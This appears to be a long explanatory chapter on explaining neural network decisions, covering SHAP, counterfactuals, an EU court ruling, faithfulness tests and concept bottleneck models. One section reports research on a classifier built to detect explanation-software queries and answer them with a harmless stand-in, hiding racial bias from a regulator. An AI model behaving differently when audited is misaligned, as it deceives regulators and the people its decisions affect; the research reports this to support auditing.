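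Software can report interactions separately. According to *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022), a version of SHAP for models built from decision trees estimates an interaction index, the kind of figure that would reveal the missing 0.30. But 30 features form 435 pairs and 4,060 triples, and a person given all of these numbers would be little better off than the applicant with the printout of weights and activations.

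The exact calculation is unmanageable for large inputs because each added feature doubles the number of sets. Lundberg and Lee therefore approximate it. In one version, they remove features and fit a linear model as LIME does, but weight the copies with a different formula, which makes the linear model's weights equal the Shapley values.

It is harder to define "not known", because a network needs a value for every input. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the expected output given the known features. If rich and poor applicants live in different neighbourhoods, knowing the neighbourhood changes the expected income and so the expected output. The neighbourhood can then get some of the credit even if the model never uses it. The usual shortcut fills in missing features as if they were independent of the known ones. This avoids the false credit, but it can run the model on combinations of features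 unlike those of any real applicant, where its output may mean little.

The three conditions also don't settle which attribution is right. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that integrated gradients is also the only method of its kind to meet a reasonable set of conditions, and the two methods can disagree. For example, a model might output the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of 0 for both and actual values of 1 and 3. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the 1, because it is the smaller number all along the path. Shapley values give each number half, because the output stays at 0 until both have changed from the baseline to their actual values. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

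### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling people what would have had to be different for the decision to change. In their example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 is refused a loan and told that she would have got it with an income of £45,000. She can use that information without knowing how the model works.

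Finding such a statement is an optimisation problem. Training keeps the data fixed and adjusts the weights. The search for a counterfactual keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the data, looking for the altered file x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the real file, f(x′) is the model's output for the altered one, and y′ is the output that would have meant approval. The first term penalises missing that target and the second penalises straying from the real file. The number λ sets the balance between them, and the software raises it step by step until the output is close enough to y′. For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest

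d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, roughly how far a typical person is from the middle value. Dividing by it puts pounds and rating points on a common scale. Adding up absolute differences favours solutions that change only a few features.

Suppose that the additive loan model is

risk = 1.90 − 0.02 × income − 0.01 × credit rating

with income in thousands of pounds and the rating out of 100. The applicant earns £30,000 and has a rating of 40, which gives 0.90 as before. (The other figures in the table follow if the average applicant earns £47,500 and has a rating of 65.) The target is 0.60. Let the median absolute deviation be £10,000 for income and 15 points for the rating. Three of the possible counterfactuals are:

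- an income of £45,000 and the same rating, at a distance of 1.5;
- a rating of 70 and the same income, at a distance of 2;
- an income of £37,500 and a rating of 55, at a distance of 1.75.

The search settles on the higher income. With λ at 25, it stops at £40,000, where the risk is still 0.70. With λ at 250, it reaches £44,500, where the risk is 0.61. As λ grows, the income approaches £45,000.

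But every combination of income and rating that brings the risk to 0.60 is a true counterfactual, and there are infinitely many. Which one the search returns depends on how distance is measured. If incomes varied less, with a median absolute deviation of £5,000, the same £15,000 rise would count as a distance of 3, and the search would return the better credit rating instead, even though the model and the applicant were the same. Wachter and colleagues accept this, and suggest giving people several counterfactuals, since the closest one may involve something the person can't change. One change may also cause another. If the applicant gets her higher income by moving to a new employer, her years in her present job will change too, which matters if the model also counts them.

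Researchers tested counterfactual explanations, which describe changes to the input that would change a prediction, on a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from race, previous grades and an entrance exam. They looked for the smallest changes that would give each student an average prediction. With a crude measure of distance, some answers set race to 0.3, although only 0 and 1 had meaning. Once the researchers forced race to be 0 or 1, the answers for Black students always included being white, which shows that the network's predictions depended on race. But a factor's absence from a counterfactual does not show that it was irrelevant. For example, a counterfactual that mentions only income does not rule out an effect of neighbourhood code, because it describes only one way to change the decision.

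For photographs, the nearest image that gets a different label often differs from the original only in ways that people can barely see. Such a counterfactual is faithful to the network, since the label does change, but people can't use it to reason about the decision.

But counterfactuals can distinguish the two loan models that SHAP could not. If an average value stands in for an unknown one, an applicant with the same income but an average credit history would have a risk of 0.50 in the joint model and get the loan, whereas in the additive model her risk would be 0.65 and she would be refused.

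### How close are these outputs to everyday explanations?

Miller found that people want explanations that are contrastive, selective and causal, and that suit the listener. None of these methods takes account of what the listener already knows. They differ in whether their explanations are contrastive, selective or causal.

| Method | Contrastive? | Selective? | Causal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | No | No, every pixel gets a value | Effects of tiny changes only |
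| Grad-CAM | Partly, with a separate map for each class | Partly, by region | Approximate effects of internal feature maps |
| Integrated gradients | Yes, with a chosen baseline | No | Effects added up along one path |
| LIME | Only with the absence of words or patches | Yes, at most K | Estimated effects of removing parts |
| SHAP | Only with an average output | No | Depends on how missing features are filled in |
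| Counterfactual | Yes, with a different decision | Yes, if few features change | A change sufficient to alter the output |

Whether an explanation is contrastive depends partly on how people use the method. Suppose that a network, not the score sheet, refused the applicant with the missed payment and approved her brother. If the bank uses the brother's file as the baseline for integrated gradients, her debts get an attribution of zero because they are the same as his. The missed payment gets all the attribution, as it should in an answer to "Why me and not him?" Using an average applicant as the baseline would compare her with that applicant instead of her brother. A variant of Grad-CAM reverses the sign of the gradients to highlight regions that count against a class. In a picture of a dog and a cat, it can highlight the dog as the reason the network is not more confident of "cat".

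These methods all select what to include in an explanation by a fixed rule, whether or not a listener would find it relevant. LIME keeps the image patches that best predict the model's output, and a counterfactual search keeps the smallest changes that would alter it. At best, these methods identify which inputs affected the output. They don't show that a higher income would make a loan applicant more likely to repay, or what steps the network took to get from the applicant's file to its estimate.

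Mittelstadt and colleagues compare local approximations such as LIME to Newtonian physics, which engineers can rely on because they know where it becomes inaccurate. An expert who knows an approximation's limits in the same way can use it to answer "what if" questions, but a refused applicant usually has no way of knowing those limits.

### What a court expects an explanation to contain

In 2017, Wachter and colleagues argued that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gave such an applicant no legally binding right to an explanation. But in February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22) that the GDPR gives people subject to automated decisions "a genuine right to an explanation".

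A mobile phone company refused a woman in Austria a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". An Austrian court found that this did not let her understand how the agency had arrived at her score. The score also seemed to contradict the refusal, because it suggested that her credit was very good. A court-appointed expert thought the agency should disclose the data it had used, the mathematical formula, the woman's value for each factor and the ranges within which different data get the same value.

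The Court of Justice instead held that an explanation must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise, intelligible and easily accessible form. The person must be able to understand which of their data the system used and, according to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), how it used them. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The system's complexity does not excuse the company from explaining it. The explanation is meant to help people exercise their right to contest automated decisions, which they can hardly do without understanding the reasons.

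The Court suggested that the Austrian court might find it sufficient to tell the woman to what extent a variation in her data would have led to a different result. That is close to a counterfactual explanation, though the Court did not prescribe a method. A single counterfactual could be true and easy to follow but leave out most of the procedure, so it is uncertain how many variations an applicant would need to hear to know the principles "actually applied".

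Trade secrets do not justify withholding all information either. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. If the assessment used to turn the woman down really did differ from the score she received, Dun & Bradstreet has to explain the difference.

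## Do those explanations describe what the network did?

A correctly calculated attribution can still mislead people about how a network reached its output. Researchers have no known correct explanation to compare it with, so they test explanations indirectly. They change the input, the network or the task in a known way and see whether the explanation fits what happens.

### Deleting the important parts

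If a heat map correctly identifies the pixels that matter, removing them should harm the network's performance more than removing others. In a *deletion test*, researchers grey out the highest-scoring pixels first, a few per cent at a time, and plot the network's score for its original answer against the share of pixels removed. The faster the curve falls, the better the explanation. An *insertion test* starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the highest-scoring pixels first, so a faster rise indicates a better explanation. Both tests take little compute, since they only involve running a trained network on altered images.

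A photograph full of grey holes is unlike anything in the training data, so the network may fail on it either because the evidence is gone or because the image is so unusual. The curve looks the same in both cases. The same problem arises with loan files. If someone replaces a wealthy applicant's income with the average but leaves her large mortgage payments unchanged, the network has to score an applicant who is very unlikely to exist.

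Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tested ResNet-50, a standard image classifier that labelled 76.68 per cent of test photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent. They then trained a new network on photographs damaged in the same way, and it reached 63.53 per cent. Most of the useful information had survived the damage, so the first network's accuracy fell mainly because the damaged images were unlike those it had been trained on.

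An experiment with artificial data shows how badly this can distort the test. Only four of the 16 features carried any information, and Hooker and colleagues deliberately ranked the useless ones as most important. When they deleted these features without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly, so the worst possible explanation looked like a good one.

Their remedy, ROAR (remove and retrain), is to compute a heat map for every training and test image, replace the top-scoring 10 to 90 per cent of pixels, train new networks from scratch on the altered images and measure how much accuracy drops. Hooker and colleagues tried 18 versions of attribution methods on three sets of photographs. Removing the pixels ranked highest by three of the basic methods reduced accuracy less than removing pixels at random. These methods were plain gradients, integrated gradients and *guided backpropagation*,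 a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the layers. Two other methods, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better than chance. Both compute heat maps for many noisy copies of an image. SmoothGrad-Squared then averages the squares of these maps, while VarGrad takes their variance.

But ROAR tests a new network, not the one the heat maps were meant to explain. Suppose income and job title carry much the same information, and the bank's network uses only income. When ROAR removes income and retrains the network, the new network can use job title instead and lose almost no accuracy, so a perfectly faithful explanation would score badly. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) also points out that ROAR concerns which variables matter for a model's accuracy, whereas a refused applicant wants to know which ones mattered in her own case.

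A heat map can also get a better ROAR score without explaining the network any better. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023, latest version 2026) blurred heat maps before running the test. Blurring uses only the heat map, so it can't add information about the network. Yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and the score on ROAD, a variant designed to avoid some of ROAR's flaws, in 78 of 81.

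The shape of the removed areas seems to be responsible. On a set of bird photographs, retrained networks were still right 71 per cent of the time when half the pixels were removed at scattered random positions, but only 28 per cent when half were removed in a single random rectangle. A network can use the surrounding pixels to make up for scattered gaps, but a rectangle may hide the whole bird. Methods that mark compact regions therefore have an advantage whether or not the network relied on those regions. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), Grad-CAM scored slightly better on ROAR than a newly proposed method until the researchers smoothed the new method's maps. VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared may have had the same advantage as Grad-CAM, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that both tended to remove whole objects.

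### Tests with a planted rule

Researchers can check an explanation against a known answer if they decide in advance which part of an image a network must use. The classifier that learned to recognise wolves by the snow behind them was used in a test of this kind. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) added a rectangle, the outline of a circle or nothing to images of handwritten digits. They trained one network to name the digit and another to name the addition. Each was right 99 per cent of the time, which required using the right object. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the digit for the first network and the added shape for the second.

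In a harder version, each image combined two photographs, and the network had to name only the object that was on a particular list. When an image showed an espresso next to a baboon, both methods marked only the espresso.

These tests give clear results, but on easy cases. The object that matters is separate from the one that doesn't, so a map only has to highlight the right part of the image. Success doesn't show that a method can separate the effect of debt from that of income when a network combines them in hundreds of units. The tests may also judge explanations against the wrong cue if the network finds one that nobody planted. This is a greater risk with the network trained on paired photographs, which was right only about 77 per cent of the time, than with one that is right 99 per cent of the time.

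### Scrambling the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether heat maps depend on what the network has learned. They took a trained image classifier, Inception v3, and replaced its weights with random numbers in 17 stages, starting at the output and working back until no learned weights remained. At each stage, they compared the new heat map for an image with the original. A map that reflects what the network learned should change greatly as the weights become random.

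Randomizing the network's weights changed the maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM, but maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed, even when every weight was random. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a guided backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled a 7. The networks memorised more than 95 per cent of these false labels but did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit, as if the network had learned to recognise digits.

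The result for integrated gradients depended on how the researchers compared the maps. The outline of a bird remained visible through several stages of scrambling. But when the researchers distinguished pixels that counted for the answer from those that counted against it, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost immediately. Integrated gradients multiplies gradients by pixel values, so the outline of the image can appear in the map even when the gradients are meaningless.

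Adebayo and colleagues noticed that some heat maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without any training. Outlines often coincide with the object in a photograph, so someone who already knows that the answer is "bird" will find a traced bird convincing, even though the tracing contains no information about the network.

Later papers disputed how much the test proves. Yona and Greenfeld argued that a method may fail the test because of the images chosen. A digit on a black background is the only thing to highlight, so a trained network and a random one can produce similar maps even if the method works properly. On their own tasks, guided backpropagation produced clearly different maps for trained and untrained networks. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) likewise concludes that failing the test on one task doesn't show that a method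 ignores the weights in general.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that the test gives a high score to any map that changes when the network's weights are randomized, so a method that outputs pure noise scores extremely well. Gradients in these networks are also noisy, which may partly explain why they pass.

Second, scrambling the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the upper layers can't either, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after the scrambling. When Binder and colleagues covered parts of images with blurred patches, guided backpropagation matched the effects on the network much better than plain gradients or integrated gradients did.

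The second problem doesn't explain the last stage of the original experiment, where every layer was random. Both replies also accept that an explanation should depend on the network, but they undermine using the test to rank or certify methods. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) still treats a large change after scrambling as a sign that the highlighted regions are the ones the model uses, although an explanation made of random noise would change just as much.

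Whether guided backpropagation counts as faithful depends on the test. It fails the scrambling test and scores worse than chance on ROAR, but it does well when researchers cover parts of the image, and it finds a planted object.

### A biased classifier that looked innocent

All of these tests assume that the network's developer is honest. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, considered a developer who wants to hide discrimination from a regulator. The regulator can submit files to the classifier and run LIME or SHAP on it, but can't look inside. But the altered files that both methods submit look odd. A developer can exploit this with a classifier of the form

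e(x) = f(x) if x looks like a real record, and ψ(x) otherwise

Here f makes the decisions that people receive, and ψ is a harmless stand-in that answers the explanation software's queries. Slack and colleagues trained a standard detector on real records and altered copies to tell the two kinds of input apart.

In the main experiment, f used only race to predict whether each of 6,172 defendants in Florida was at high risk of reoffending, while ψ used a made-up feature unrelated to race. Without the disguise, LIME correctly gave race a weight of −0.42 for one defendant and every other feature zero. With the disguise, it gave race zero and the made-up feature 0.42. LIME ranked the made-up feature first for every defendant in the test set, even though the disguised classifier still based all of its predictions for them on race.

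The attack worked less often against SHAP. It moved race out of first place for 84 per cent of defendants, or 67 per cent when ψ used two irrelevant features. The classifier built to attack SHAP also matched the biased one less often, making the same decision for only 91 per cent of defendants. On 1,000 German credit records, where f used only gender, the attack succeeded for 91 per cent of applicants with LIME and 85 per cent with SHAP.

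The attack requires a dishonest developer, but the weakness it exploits exists without one, since LIME and SHAP also send odd inputs to honestly built networks. A regulator could probably catch this attack by changing only the race in real records. Most of the changed records would still look real, so the classifier would use f and its decisions would change. Researchers are still working on explanation methods that resist the attack, as in *SHLIME* (2025).

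### When explanations disagree

Practitioners often run several explanation methods on the same prediction and have to decide what to do when the results differ. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often seen methods disagree. They worried when methods picked different top features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs, but not when only the numbers differed, because LIME's weights and Shapley values have different meanings. One interviewee recalled a refused loan where a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal under one method and against it under another.

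Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into measures. The simplest is

feature agreement = (number of features in both top-k lists) / k

A stricter measure, *rank agreement*, counts a feature only if it has the same position in two methods' lists of the most important features. The comparison covered six methods and four sets of data. For a network that sorted sentences from news articles by topic, rank agreement over the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. For photographs, LIME and SHAP largely agreed about which regions mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

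Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. If predicted risk levels off at high debts, the gradient for debt is zero there, but integrated gradients still gives debt a large score. The gradient measures the effect of one more pound of debt, while integrated gradients measures the effect of all the debt compared with a baseline. A practitioner who asks only which feature was "important" could mean either effect.

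In a second study, 25 researchers and practitioners saw pairs of explanations for the same prediction. When they thought the two disagreed, they said which they would rely on. They chose SHAP in 66.7 per cent of the disagreements that involved it, compared with 7 per cent for a method that multiplies the gradient by the input. The most common reasons were a method's theory or publication date (33 per cent) and a match with the participant's own intuition (32 per cent). Fourteen participants had met such disagreements in their own work. Seven of them relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and two suggested measuring faithfulness.

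People who choose the explanation that matches their intuition are judging explanations by their plausibility. With the wolf classifier, they would have preferred an explanation that highlighted the animal over the correct one, which highlighted the snow.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training networks so that explanation methods agree about them. This would make the practitioner's choice easier, but methods that agree can still all be wrong. Disagreement can also be a useful warning. Slack and colleagues found that the classifiers they built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, so a regulator who ran both would have had reason to investigate.

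### What SHAP and integrated gradients can't reveal

Some of these failures have a mathematical cause. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a result about every attribution method with two properties. A method is *complete* if its attributions add up to the difference between the output and the average output over the baseline:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₚ = f(x) − E[f(X)]

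Here φⱼ is the attribution of feature j, x is the actual input, and X stands for inputs from the baseline. A method is *linear* if, whenever a model adds up one function of each feature, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties, and people often cite such properties as reasons to trust these methods.

Suppose an applicant wants to know whether earning slightly more would lower her estimated risk. For simplicity, let the risk depend only on income. She earns £30,000, and her risk is 0.30. At the baseline income of £20,000, the risk is 0.50. Completeness requires income's attribution to be 0.30 − 0.50 = −0.20, whatever the risk is at other incomes.

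In one model, the risk falls by 0.02 for every extra £1,000 of income. In another, it falls to 0.10 at £25,000 and then climbs by 0.04 per £1,000. Income gets an attribution of −0.20 in both, although a pay rise would lower her risk in the first model and raise it in the second. In a third model, the risk might be 0.30 at £20,000, rise, and then fall steeply, passing 0.30 again at £30,000. Income would get an attribution of zero, even though her risk is very sensitive to it.

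The general proof extends this idea. For any behaviour near the applicant and any attribution, Bilodeau and colleagues construct a model that has both. They keep the chosen behaviour nearby and bend the function further away until the attribution comes out as required. For this they need a baseline that includes some values outside the neighbourhood of interest, and a family of models flexible enough to contain the bent functions. Neural networks of reasonable size are flexible enough. It follows that any test that uses only the attribution to decide between two kinds of local behaviour, such as rising and falling risk, satisfies

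specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the probability that the test detects rising risk, and specificity is the probability that it detects falling risk. Each is calculated for the model on which the test does worst. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, and no test based on SHAP or integrated gradients can guarantee a better combination.

The worst model may be unusual, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on networks trained in the ordinary way. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. To find the right answers, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range and recorded the output. They then checked how well attributions indicated whether increasing the feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance in almost every case.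 Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not on images. The image test was harsh because it concerned single pixels, and people normally look at whole regions of a heat map.

Bilodeau and colleagues cite a published study of the eligibility rules for cancer drug trials, in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the measured benefit to patients. The theorem shows that a value near zero doesn't establish the absence of an effect.

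The theorem doesn't apply to LIME or to plain gradients, which are reliable for small enough changes. If the model is linear, all the common methods give the right answer. The theorem also doesn't show that Shapley values are wrong as a way to divide up the difference between one applicant's risk and the average, but they don't show what would happen if something about the applicant changed.

The bank can find that out by running the applicant's file again with a higher income. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that enough such runs will answer this kind of question if there is a limit on how steeply the output can change. In their example, checking whether a network responds to a ten-pixel watermark takes about 20,000 runs to reach a detection rate above 90 per cent with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that might act together.

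### The horse and the photographer's tag

Attribution can still help people decide what to try. In the best-known case, *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes an image classifier, of an older type than neural networks, that recognised horses well in a standard collection of photographs. For many of the horse pictures, the heat maps highlighted a corner of the image instead of the animal. The corner contained a photographer's source tag, which appeared on about a fifth of the horse pictures in the collection. Accuracy figures had not revealed this because horse pictures in the test set carried the tag too.

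The researchers then removed the tag from the images, and the classifier no longer recognised the horses. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, the classifier labelled it a horse. These results would be just as convincing if the researchers had only guessed that the tag mattered, so the evidence doesn't depend on the heat maps being faithful in general. But a photograph has too many possible cues to test them all, and the heat maps showed the researchers where to look.

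A suspicious heat map is therefore more informative than a reassuring one, because it leads to an experiment that can confirm or refute it. If a map highlights the horse, the classifier may be using the horse, but an edge detector would highlight the horse too.

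## Can a network be built so that its reasoning is visible?

Heat maps, attributions and counterfactuals explain networks that were not designed to be explainable. Designers can instead restrict a model from the start so that people can follow its reasoning. The bank's score sheet works this way, but it has only a few inputs, and each already means something to a reader. The individual pixels of an X-ray don't, so the designers of a network that receives them have to create readable steps inside it.

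### Rudin's argument

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that courts, hospitals and lenders should use interpretable models instead of explaining opaque ones. By an interpretable model she usually means one whose form the designers have limited to suit the field, for instance to a few rules or a sum of separate terms. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

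1. An explanation of a black box is a second model that imitates the first.
2. If the second model always agreed with the black box, people could use it instead, and the black box would be unnecessary.
3. An explanation of a black box that people still need must therefore disagree with it sometimes.
4. People can't tell when it disagrees, so they can't trust the explanation, or the black box on the strength of it.
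5. For most serious decisions, an interpretable model can be just as accurate.

The argument applies to LIME, which fits a second model, but not to a statement such as "the network would have approved you with an income of £45,000". The bank can check that statement by running the network, and it can be exactly true, but it can't replace the network. A partial explanation can therefore be true and useful without making the network unnecessary.

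Rudin objects to counterfactuals because people often know something that the model doesn't, and a counterfactual doesn't tell them how to allow for it. COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict reoffending, ignores the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to take that into account themselves. She suspects that many don't know this. If the formula were public, they could see what was missing.

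Her example of an untrustworthy explanation is one that agrees with the black box 90 per cent of the time. People can rely on such an explanation only if they know which cases make up the other 10 per cent. If it failed only for applicants with very high incomes, a loan officer could use it safely for everyone else. LIME and SHAP rarely come with that information, so her conclusion often holds for them. An untrustworthy explanation doesn't make the black box untrustworthy, since the black box may still have a good track record.

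An explanation model can match every output of the original model and still be unfaithful, because two models can produce the same outputs from different inputs. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that their model depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race.

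The claim about accuracy needs evidence. Rudin offers a model of three rules, which predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. CORELS, the program that found the rules, looks for the list that minimises

share of past cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ at 0.01, an extra rule must reduce error by at least one percentage point to be included. On records from Broward County in Florida, the three rules were as accurate as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of entries at random, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake.

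This comparison reveals little about neural networks, because COMPAS isn't one. According to Rudin, its documentation suggests that people could read the model if its owner published it. Her work on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid is more relevant. Different algorithms varied in performance by at most 1 per cent, while readable results helped the team find faults in the data, which improved the predictions much more than the choice of algorithm did. Her claim that complex models rarely do better than simple ones applies only to data with meaningful features, such as age or debt. For images, she claims only that designers can add some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy.

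### One curve for each feature

A *generalised additive model* gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results. For the bank, it might be

log-odds of default = b + f₁(debts) + f₂(income) + f₃(missed payments)

The log-odds is the logarithm of risk/(1 − risk), so any total corresponds to a risk between 0 and 1. Suppose b is −1.5 and the curves give an applicant 0.9 for debts at 45 per cent of income, 0.2 for her income and 0.4 for one missed payment. The total is 0, which means a risk of 50 per cent. If her debts were 30 per cent of income and the debt curve gave −0.3, the total would be −1.2 and the risk 23 per cent, just below the bank's limit of 25 per cent.

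The curves can bend, level off or reverse. Each can even be a small neural network, because the network has only one input and a plot of its output over that input's whole range shows everything it computes. The plot also shows the effect of one more pound of debt, which gradients measure, and the effect of all the debt, which integrated gradients measure.

The restriction is that no feature can change the effect of another. The joint loan model used to illustrate SHAP put the risk at 0.90 with both features known. A model with this restriction that matched the other three figures would put it at only 0.61. Designers can add a term for a chosen pair of features and display it as a coloured grid, but each added term gives readers another grid to interpret.

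*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) used additive models with some pair terms to predict which pneumonia patients would die. Given one patient who died and one who survived, the model ranked the first as the higher risk about 86 per cent of the time, against 85 per cent for a random forest, a much less readable method that combines many decision trees. The model's curves also showed that asthma appeared to lower the risk of death. Hospitals had been sending pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment saved many of them. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have risked sending home patients with asthma who needed intensive care.

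Because asthma had its own term, doctors could find the problem and remove it. An opaque model trained on the same records could have learned the same pattern without anyone noticing. Even so, doctors needed medical knowledge to recognize that the asthma term was misleading. As with MYCIN's rules, people who can see a step still need expertise to judge whether it is a good one.

### Correcting a concept in a knee X-ray

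Additive models suit tables. A curve for each pixel of a photograph would be useless, because a single pixel means nothing by itself. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, therefore divided the work between two functions:

c = g(x), then y = f(c)

Here x is a knee X-ray and c is a list of ten features that radiologists use, such as narrowing of the space in the joint, bone spurs and calcification. The output y is the severity of arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3. The layer that holds c is the *concept bottleneck*. The function f receives only c, so any information the network uses to grade the knee must pass through those ten numbers.

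Suppose, for simplicity, that f uses two concepts, each on a scale from 0 to 3:

grade = 0.2 + 0.7 × narrowing + 0.4 × spurs

For one X-ray, g outputs 1 for narrowing and 2 for spurs. The grade is 0.2 + 0.7 + 0.8 = 1.7, which rounds to 2. A radiologist sees that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image and changes the 2 to 0. The grade falls to 0.9, which rounds to 1. She changed the decision by correcting the reason for it, which a heat map over the same spot would not have let her do.

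Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing the network's concept values with those recorded in the data, mostly by a single radiologist. Correcting two concepts reduced the typical error in the grade from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. They did not test the system with doctors, who would have to notice which concepts were wrong.

Training affects whether corrections work. In the *joint* version, g and f learn together by minimising

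error in y + λ × error in c

With λ at 0.01, training put little weight on matching the radiologists' concepts, and replacing the network's concept values with the recorded ones made the grades slightly worse. The function f had learned to use whatever numbers g supplied under the name "spurs". The step from concepts to grade was also harder to read than the two-term formula above, because f was a small three-layer network. When Koh and colleagues replaced f with a weighted sum, corrections helped less, and they could not explain why.

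The bottleneck did not make the grades less accurate. The joint version's typical error was 0.418, compared with 0.441 for an ordinary network. On photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts such as wing colour, the joint version did slightly worse, misidentifying 19.9 per cent of the birds compared with the ordinary network's 17.5 per cent. It did better when the researchers pasted each species onto one kind of background for training and a different kind for testing, getting 48.2 per cent wrong compared with the ordinary network's 62.7 per cent. Many species share a concept such as "black wing", so the concept appears against many backgrounds, and the network is less likely to confuse it with any one of them.

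*Knee-xRAI* (2026) presents a more recent system for grading knees that measures joint space and bone spurs separately. Without the evidence about joint space, the system recognised none of the most severe cases, down from 88 per cent. That is reassuring about the final step, since doctors define the higher grades by the loss of joint space. The spur readings are less reassuring, and a clear rule for combining concepts can't make up for reading them poorly. Agreement with human labels on spurs averaged only 0.38 across four parts of the knee, and was 0.10 in one of them, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

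### When a concept carries more than its name

Suppose the bank's network outputs 0.81 for "heavy debts" when an applicant lives in one neighbourhood, and 0.84 when someone with identical debts lives in another. During training, the final step can learn to treat that small difference as evidence about the neighbourhood. The bank would then report that it had refused the second applicant for heavy debts. The arithmetic would be correct, but the "heavy debts" score would also carry information about the neighbourhood, which researchers call *leakage*.

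The clearest evidence of leakage comes from networks with meaningless concepts. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) replaced the bird concepts in an existing method with random words. The method still came close to the accuracy of an ordinary network, even though each decision depended on only one or two "concepts". This was because the method marked a concept as present only in pictures of the species to which it had assigned that concept, so learning the concept amounted to learning the species. When the researchers labelled each concept across all species, accuracy dropped sharply for both random and real concepts.

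Leakage can also occur with better labels if the bottleneck is too wide. A layer with hundreds of numbers can pass on nearly everything that the layer before it held, whatever names the numbers have. To limit this, De Santis and colleagues count how many concepts contribute to a decision. The contribution of a concept is the size of

concept value × its weight for the class

and their measure is the smallest number of concepts that together supply 95 per cent of the total. They train the final layer to keep this number low. With about five concepts per decision, real concepts did better than random words on the birds. With ten or more, the two were about equally accurate, so the names no longer made a difference.

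Their own method, which MIT News announced in March 2026 in *Improving AI models' ability to explain their predictions*, starts from an ordinary image network that has already learned its task. A second network, called a *sparse autoencoder*, picks out recurring visual patterns by rewriting the first network's activations as a longer list of numbers, only a few of which are active at once. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 names each pattern and marks whether it appears in each of up to 1,000 pictures. A new concept layer learns from these labels, and a final layer combines the concepts into a weighted sum.

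The model misdiagnosed one photograph of a skin lesion as a common skin cancer, mainly because of the concept "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests". Setting that concept to zero corrected the diagnosis. The largest network they converted was ResNet-50, which has about 23 million parameters according to Zhou and Jiang's table. It needed 2,648 concepts to sort everyday photographs into 1,000 classes, and naming and labelling them cost about $420 at the stated prices. After conversion, its accuracy fell from 76.15 to 72.18 per cent.

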